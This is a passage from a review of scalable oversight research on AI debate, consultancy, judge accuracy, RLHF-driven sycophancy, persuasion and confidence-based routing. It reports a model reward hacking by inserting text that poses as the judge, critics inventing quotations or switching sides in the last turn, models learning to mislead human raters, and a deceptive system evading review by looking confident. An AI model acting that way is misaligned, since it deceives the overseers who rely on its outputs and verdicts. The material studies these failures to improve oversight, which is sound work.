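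2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false parts is. The rules compare his earlier estimate with what these new ones imply for the claim as a whole. If they differ, Alice gains in proportion to the difference when she named the right direction, and loses when she named the wrong one.
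4. Alice picks one part, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with that part as the claim. Later rounds carry larger rewards.
5. In the last round, the human judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that the claim is almost certainly false and gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, because he is also saying that one of the ten parts is false. Alice has to pick a part and bet that his estimate for it is too low or too high. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so she averages zero. Betting that it is too high also averages zero. Bob wins without finding the flaw, because Alice can't find a mistake in his estimates.

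A dishonest Bob could try the same tactic when all ten parts are true. He would be completely wrong about the claim but off by only 0.1 on each part, so an honest Alice would gain very little by exposing him. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that if each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number.

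When a conclusion needs all ten of its parts, ρ is 10, because the ten risks of error can add up. A conclusion that depends on a majority can be much more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, at least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong. If each has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that a quarter or more are wrong is at most 4 percent, even if their errors are related. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

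Alice must also know the correct answer to every part that could come up. Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable form of training, if it converges, leads Alice to correctly answer all but a small share of questions. If her only arguments are unstable, she may lose even when she is right, but Bob can still defeat false claims.

The guarantee has further limits. If Alice splits each claim into q parts, the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten parts, so she has to use only a few. The training signal weakens with every level of splitting, and getting a useful signal from d levels takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, or about 1,000 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy using the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. Ordinary training would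 have to find the strategy some other way.

The debaters must also be similar in knowledge and ability. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that any result of this kind needs Bob to know what Alice knows, and that he would expect it to fail if Alice were a much stronger model.

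### Do real questions have stable arguments?

Barnes wrote in the same discussion that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. It excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step has to be correct. She saw more hope that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or that a future protocol might recognise when the debaters could have found a flaw if there had been one. Irving agreed and said that his team hoped to run more experiments with people.

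Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect scientific and legal questions to be stable when they depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence, and regard mathematical proofs as the typical unstable case. They suggest having computers check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. This would help when a question divides cleanly into those parts, but it is less clear how to handle a safety review of a large program, where one hidden flaw matters and people still have to judge what counts as a flaw.

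Stability turned out to be hard to avoid. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then choose a part to debate further or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a statistical assumption, when at most half do. She must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he checks one of her supporting papers at random, he will catch her at least one time in four. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single false report could have changed the outcome, and a random check might catch her only one time in 50. The protocol lets Bob reject that argument as too sensitive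 to a single error.

With three levels of splitting and ρ at 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so about 290 debates give a 99 percent chance of catching it. Splitting each claim into 99 parts three times would produce nearly a million claims at the bottom of the tree. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, not just on average as in the earlier protocol. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues say makes training much more stable. That would ease the worry from 2018 that debaters might shift between honesty and dishonesty.

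Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if all it can do is ask the judge questions. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ questions. For a contract that a single bad clause can ruin, ρ is as large as the number of parts, and debate saves little work compared with checking everything. All earlier theory of debate also treated the judge as a black box, so a better protocol would have to use some regularity in how people judge.

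## Do judges reach better answers when AI systems debate?

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. Some researchers hide information from the judge, such as the story that the questions are about. Others show the judge everything but choose a judge who is less able than the debaters, which is closer to the problem of supervising a very capable AI system. Debate has usually helped judges who lacked information. It has sometimes helped less able judges, but has also sometimes made no difference or made them less accurate.

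### Debates about hidden evidence

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018, with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that tried to recognise a digit from six pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image each named a digit, and they took turns choosing pixels to reveal. They couldn't fake the pixels. After these debates, the judge was right 88.9 percent of the time.

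Debaters can distort words more easily than pixels. In 2022, Parrish and others had people debate reading-comprehension questions in one or two turns. According to Shah and colleagues, neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and others had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with strong human debaters who could read a passage that the judges couldn't. Judges did better after debates than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to bring up. But debate didn't help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

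In 2024, Khan and others found that debates between AI systems helped judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't read. The judges did see short quotations that had been checked against the passage. AI judges were right 48 percent of the time without a debate and 76 percent with one. For human judges, the figures were 60 and 88 percent. When the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness, the judges became more accurate.

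A judge who can't see the passage gains from any genuine quotation, so these results don't show whether debate helps people weigh evidence they already have. Another 2024 study, by Kenton and others, used mathematics, code, logic and image problems that the judge could see in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Rein, also in 2024, had AI systems debate code in front of people who had never programmed, and the results were mostly negative.

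### Choosing a comparison

How useful debate looks depends on the alternative. In the usual form of consultancy, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. In one early experiment, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge believed its adviser about 90 percent of the time. Such a judge is right in

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 percent

of cases, no better than a coin toss, however much the adviser knows. If the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 75 percent of the time, the same judge reaches 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 percent. A debate that led to 65 percent accuracy would therefore look like a clear success against the adviser with assigned answers and a failure against the adviser with a free choice.

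Assigning advisers their answers tests whether a judge can resist one who is trying to mislead, while letting them choose is closer to how people use chatbots today. Some researchers instead compare debate with the judge's own earlier answer, or with two advisers who never reply to each other. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other oversight protocols, so a good result for debate may be weak evidence of whether another method would do better.

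### People who already have an opinion

The judges in the 2023 study began with no strong view of the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people do have strong views. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half sceptical of them, and asked whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser and could cite reference sources. The judges answered before and after three rounds of discussion, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

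| Judges' accuracy, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. It changed people's answers 75 percent of the time when they had been wrong and it argued for the truth, and about half the time when they had been right and it argued for a falsehood. Debate misled people with mainstream beliefs less often. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods was not statistically significant.

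*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and wrote at most 100 words per turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

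The debate group's accuracy started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may only mean that people became less sure of a false belief. In a separate group asked about a different claim on the same topic, 58.4 percent answered correctly after the debate, which was not significantly better than chance. Still, across the debate and group experiments, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, though only 28 percent of answers were that confident.

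Weighting votes by confidence worked best, raising group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

### When the judge is another AI

Developers would probably use AI judges for most verdicts in training. Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges on the same claims. The models in this table had no instructions about what to believe.

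| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The large commercial models already knew most of the answers, so debate could help them less. This doesn't explain the result for Gemma, a small model that lost about 25 points. When the researchers told models to hold a false belief, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1 to 8.1 percent.

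Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5 percent of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the rates were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Adding copies of one judge doesn't correct its weaknesses, just as voting fails in IDA when copies share their errors.

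Rahman and colleagues reported that AI judges given human-like personas judged 78.5 percent of the COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for people. The AI judges' figure doesn't show how much the debate contributed, because it measures only their accuracy afterward.

### How able the judge must be

Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate would help only judges above some minimum level of ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for that level. In their experiments, a strong model called the proposer solved a problem, and a critic of equal strength stated whether the solution was right and why. The two then exchanged replies, and a weaker model judged the solution. They compared this with a version of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

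Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal first ran tests on programming and logic puzzles, then added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an expanded account from June 2026. Debate made the judge between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points more accurate than consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, and had no clear effect in the other three. The gains came mostly from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted, which matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for it.

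They found that, for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. The weakest judges summarised the objections instead, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. A perfect score is 1.

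| Strong model / judge, subject | Solution only | With proposer's defence | With critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

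In the first three rows, nearly all of the improvement comes from the critic's opening message, and the replies add little or nothing. In the gpt-oss row, whether debate helped depends on the comparison. Debate beat consultancy, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, because the proposer's defence had misled it and the critic only offset that effect.

Even the more capable judges relied heavily on the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's view without scrutiny. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so neither side had to argue for something it thought false. Michael commented that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that research on oversight needs to test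 the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their game was not adversarial and said they hoped to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial games.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debates about common misconceptions and also found that judges with greater general ability did better, while the debaters' ability made no difference to how often they won. For a given gap in ability, debate did best of the study's four oversight games, according to Elasky and colleagues, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

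In theory, most of the benefit of debate comes from later rounds. But nothing made the debaters in these experiments narrow their dispute with each reply, as Alice had to when counting primes, so the finding that replies add little may not contradict the theory. Most other experiments have also used free-form debate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines its limits as an oversight method.

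### Letting the advisers change their minds

If a judge can't tell which of two experts is right, it may help to let the experts resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two AI models on 620 expert-level questions where the models had disagreed and exactly one had been right. The models looked for the source of their disagreement, and after each exchange, either could keep its answer or adopt the other's.

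| How the judge reached an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never reply to each other | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser, without a judge | 64.6% |

Because one of the two advisers was always right, choosing between them by coin toss would have been right 50 percent of the time. Standard debate therefore gave these judges almost no help in choosing between the two answers. Disagreement resolution did better mainly because the judges rarely had to choose. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. Always trusting the better adviser would have worked slightly better than disagreement resolution, although in practice people may not know which adviser that is.

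The method also depends on honest advisers. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and try to find the truth, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat both disagreement resolution and debate. Even cooperative models could persuade each other to accept a wrong answer. GPT-4o switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 36 percent of its decisions, though it made the opposite change in 50 percent. With stronger judges, the method lost its advantage, and standard debate did about three points better.

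### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Most experiments assign each debater a side, so a model often has to defend a position it would not have chosen. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this affects which debater wins. They asked four models several times, in different wordings, about moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model as judge.

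The models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had taken beforehand. This supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but only for models that haven't been trained to win debates. A debater that sincerely held a false belief would also have this advantage. However, when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own position as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

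When the debaters could choose a side after reading a description of the judge, they tended to choose the one the judge would favour over the one they had taken earlier. Speaking second was a significant advantage, which is why many experiments have both debaters write at the same time.

*Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026) doesn't assign sides. The models debate only when they disagree, and each defends its own answer. On six tasks, this worked better than relying on a single expert. But this setup can't test whether a judge would catch a model that deliberately argues for a false answer.

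### Training debaters to win

In nearly all recent experiments, the debaters were ordinary models prompted to debate. Training could make debaters more truthful or merely better at fooling the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and others trained a model by having it debate copies of itself about texts that the judge couldn't see. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate, but the researchers found no such gain when they trained models for consultancy.

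Gould and others at Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated training with less compute by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and many critiques of each solution, then picking those that scored best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, picking the solution the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. The strongest critiques worked no better than ordinary ones, so the gain came from having a critic and not from competition between two improving players. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from better critics.

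Google DeepMind trained a model on difficult competition-style mathematics problems (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). The model wrote a solution, and a weaker model judged it eight times. Its reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. In the debate version, the same model was also trained as a critic, which was rewarded with the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

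Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. It began inserting comments into its solutions in which it posed as the judge or as a critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed

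(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 percent

of the gap. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which swayed the judge even when the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that models trained on debate will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to argue against right and wrong ones alike. In a longer version of that debate, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then called it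 wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to mislead the judge by inventing quotations from the solution. The judge could have checked them against the solution, but it was easily swayed. In the earlier experiments with hidden passages, judges could rely on the quotations because they had been verified. Letting the proposer answer the critic made the weak judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. The proposer's replies may therefore matter more once training has taught critics to mislead, an effect that experiments with prompted models can't show.

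Training can also overcome bad instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because right answers won more often. They call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned. They also trained a critic by rewarding it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether for or against the solution, but it improved only slowly. The same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions accurately, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge.

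Nobody has yet tested debaters that are far more capable than any person and trained at scale to win. In the studies with human judges, the AI debaters followed prompts or had been optimised only lightly for persuasiveness. The trained debaters argued mainly in front of AI judges, about questions with known answers. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the debaters and the judge were all Gemini models with similar designs and training data. A person judging a superhuman system would have much less in common with it, and Kenton and colleagues warn that such debates might fail in quite different ways.

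## What happens when the human judge is mistaken or can be persuaded?

Debate, IDA and RLHF all depend on human verdicts, which can go wrong in three ways. Random error, such as a tired rater misreading a sentence, varies from one person to the next. Shared bias, such as a common misconception or a taste for long answers, leads most people to make the same mistakes. Induced error arises when a system learns behavior during training that makes its judges approve of wrong answers.

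### What more judges can fix

If eleven judges are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If all eleven share the same misconceptions and so always vote the same way, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose a misconception misleads every judge on a quarter of the questions, and each judge is right 80 percent of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 60 percent of the time overall.

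| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, misconception on a quarter of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

With eleven judges, the two groups are almost equally accurate, so the benefit of a small panel doesn't show how much a larger one could help.

In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how much more accurate a majority vote is than a single rater. They had 475 people check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models, with between five and six ratings per sentence on average. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority was right 80.6 percent of the time. If five such raters had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The raters' mistakes therefore clustered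 on the same sentences, because those sentences were harder or because the raters shared a bias.

### Trusting the AI too much

People can also share a tendency to believe the system they are checking. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and others reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without its help. This suggested that people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model just by questioning it.

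In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and others reanalysed those conversations and proposed a less encouraging explanation, that people may have simply given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Consistent with this, on a test of factual knowledge, people who chose the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who chose a wrong one (4.5 compared with 5.6), and people who sent none did best.

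Suppose someone knows 30 percent of the answers and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model is right 70 percent of the time. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79 percent, even though the person never finds a mistake by examining the model's reasoning. As the questions get harder, the person knows fewer of the answers and eventually approves everything. The reanalysis is indirect evidence, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. The pattern was also absent from a second task, which involved stories that people had no time to read in full.

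Recchia's team then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people could ask GPT-3.5 about difficult questions with two possible answers. They were right 69 percent of the time, while the model alone was right 75 percent. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers reached 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. The people with this list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent. GPT-4's own answers were right 75 percent of the time, so both groups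 would have done about as well by accepting them without any research.

The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though it raised their confidence in right answers more. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong judged only 39 percent of its research suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

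These experiments tested simple ways of helping non-experts, and the researchers say the results are weak evidence about stronger methods such as multi-round debate. But they knew of no public test in which an oversight method with human judges had worked better than simply listening to a frontier model argue for its chosen answer.

### How training exploits a bias

RLHF can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong one in the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. RLHF usually rewards a model for high scores but penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(λr), where r is the answer's reward and λ measures how strongly the training favours reward, and then rescales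 the results to sum to one.

Suppose a user says something false and the model can either agree or correct them. At first it agrees 20 percent of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons, so a perfectly fitted reward model scores that answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. Each increase of 1 in λ then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| λ | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
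|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Hiring more raters would give a more precise estimate of the 60 percent but would not remove the bias. Training can amplify the model's agreement with false beliefs only if the model sometimes agrees with them to begin with.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when answers with that trait have a higher average value of exp(λr) than answers without it. A few very large rewards can dominate this average, so if a few agreeing answers earn them, strong training can increase sycophancy even when corrections earn more reward on average. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from becoming more common, which in the example is 0.41. Developers can apply such a penalty only to a bias they have already identified and can detect in the model's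 answers.

It is less certain whether ordinary RLHF also makes wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
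|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but the evidence they invented for wrong answers was more believable. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the question-answering experiments. The software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model saw no passage, so it could not reward answers for being correct. When they gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent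 during training. With the newer model but the old restrictions, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the study with human judges.

According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replied that they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because real raters have no time to check long sources. If so, the experiment shows what can happen when the reward doesn't depend on the truth, which scalable oversight is meant to prevent, but it is poor evidence about training on answers that raters can check. The critics agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

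### How persuasive AI systems are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average change in agreement, relative to the change among people who chatted about a neutral topic.

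| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

The AI systems' advantage came mostly from the amount they wrote. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the other side had made things up.

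The effect of the AI conversations fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This decline matters for politics, but it offers little protection in training, where judges give their verdicts straight away. However, policy proposals have no right answer and nobody argued the other side, so these results don't show how often a debate judge would be misled.

Training a model to persuade can also make it less accurate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (2025) reports that an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people found that fine-tuning could make very small models as persuasive as large proprietary ones. The news site DIGIT reports that rewarding models for persuasion systematically reduced their factual accuracy. Optimising Khan's debaters for persuasiveness helped judges, but those debaters faced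 opponents and had their quotations verified.

Rhetoric can sway judges even when the debater using it faces an opponent. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had two AI debaters accuse different suspects in a detective story that the judges hadn't read. They used an AI model to rewrite one side's turns with jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. Across 369 judges, these tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself. The experiment also included only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tricks is probably smaller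 than 8.6 points.

### Opponents, word limits and better judges

Liu and colleagues left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. A defender of debate can fairly reply that the opponent's role is to point out such tricks, and that a critic kept accuracy from falling in Google DeepMind's debate training.

An opposing debater helps only if the judge recognises a flaw once someone points it out. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others in which a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Exploiting a judge's weaknesses this way is called judge hacking. Voudouris and others suggest using diverse juries, since a trick that works on one kind of person may fail on another.

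Short statements limit how many claims a debater can make, and they removed the AI's advantage in the persuasion study. But the AI was still as persuasive as coached elite debaters, and a word limit restricts the honest debater too.

Judges can improve with practice. When Jain and colleagues retested their pool of raters, individual accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. But Liu and colleagues cite research in which even trained judges showed anchoring, hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning.

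### Sending each question to the better judge

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, developers can rely on each where it is stronger. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed. When its confidence was 62 percent or lower, as it was for 280 of the 1,918 sentences, the researchers used the human verdict instead. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority of raters was right 71.3 percent of the time.

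| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging when it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The effect of the AI's help depended on what the raters saw. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict together made raters more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on sentences the AI had judged incorrectly. Two opposing AI arguments, similar to a one-round debate, made no significant difference. Once the raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them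 less accurate.

This method never sends the AI's confident mistakes to a person. The published figures imply that the AI misjudged about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that were not sent to a person. Those account for about three quarters of the errors left in the best version. A system trying to deceive its overseers could avoid human review by making its false answers look confident.

The gains were smaller on more varied tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that routing questions by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9 percent for AI alone to 69.3 percent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent on the questions where the AI was least confident. The AI alone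 scored 37.7 percent on these questions, and people improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions.

In the tests for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where routing brought no gain on average, some people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on a lie-detection test and 16 percent on a test of emotional intelligence. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. People therefore tended to find the same wrong answers plausible as Sonnet did, and a vote between people and Sonnet would not have exposed the mistake.

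### What each method inherits

RLHF, IDA and debate can all reduce random error by collecting more verdicts, but they deal with bias and manipulation differently. RLHF inherits its raters' shared biases and can amplify them. IDA inherits the person's misconceptions, and later rounds build on them. But the original version of IDA trains by imitation, so unlike versions that reward high scores, it gives the model no direct reward for flattering or misleading anyone.

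Debate rewards each system for exposing the other's tricks, but also for any trick that succeeds. It can correct a misconception if the judge can follow the argument against it, as many people did in the debates about unfamiliar science, but not a bias that survives the best available argument. If people and AI systems confidently make the same mistake, more debate, more votes and better routing may all fail to correct it. Developers would then need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict, such as the result of an experiment.

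## Is there a settled set of human values for a machine to learn?

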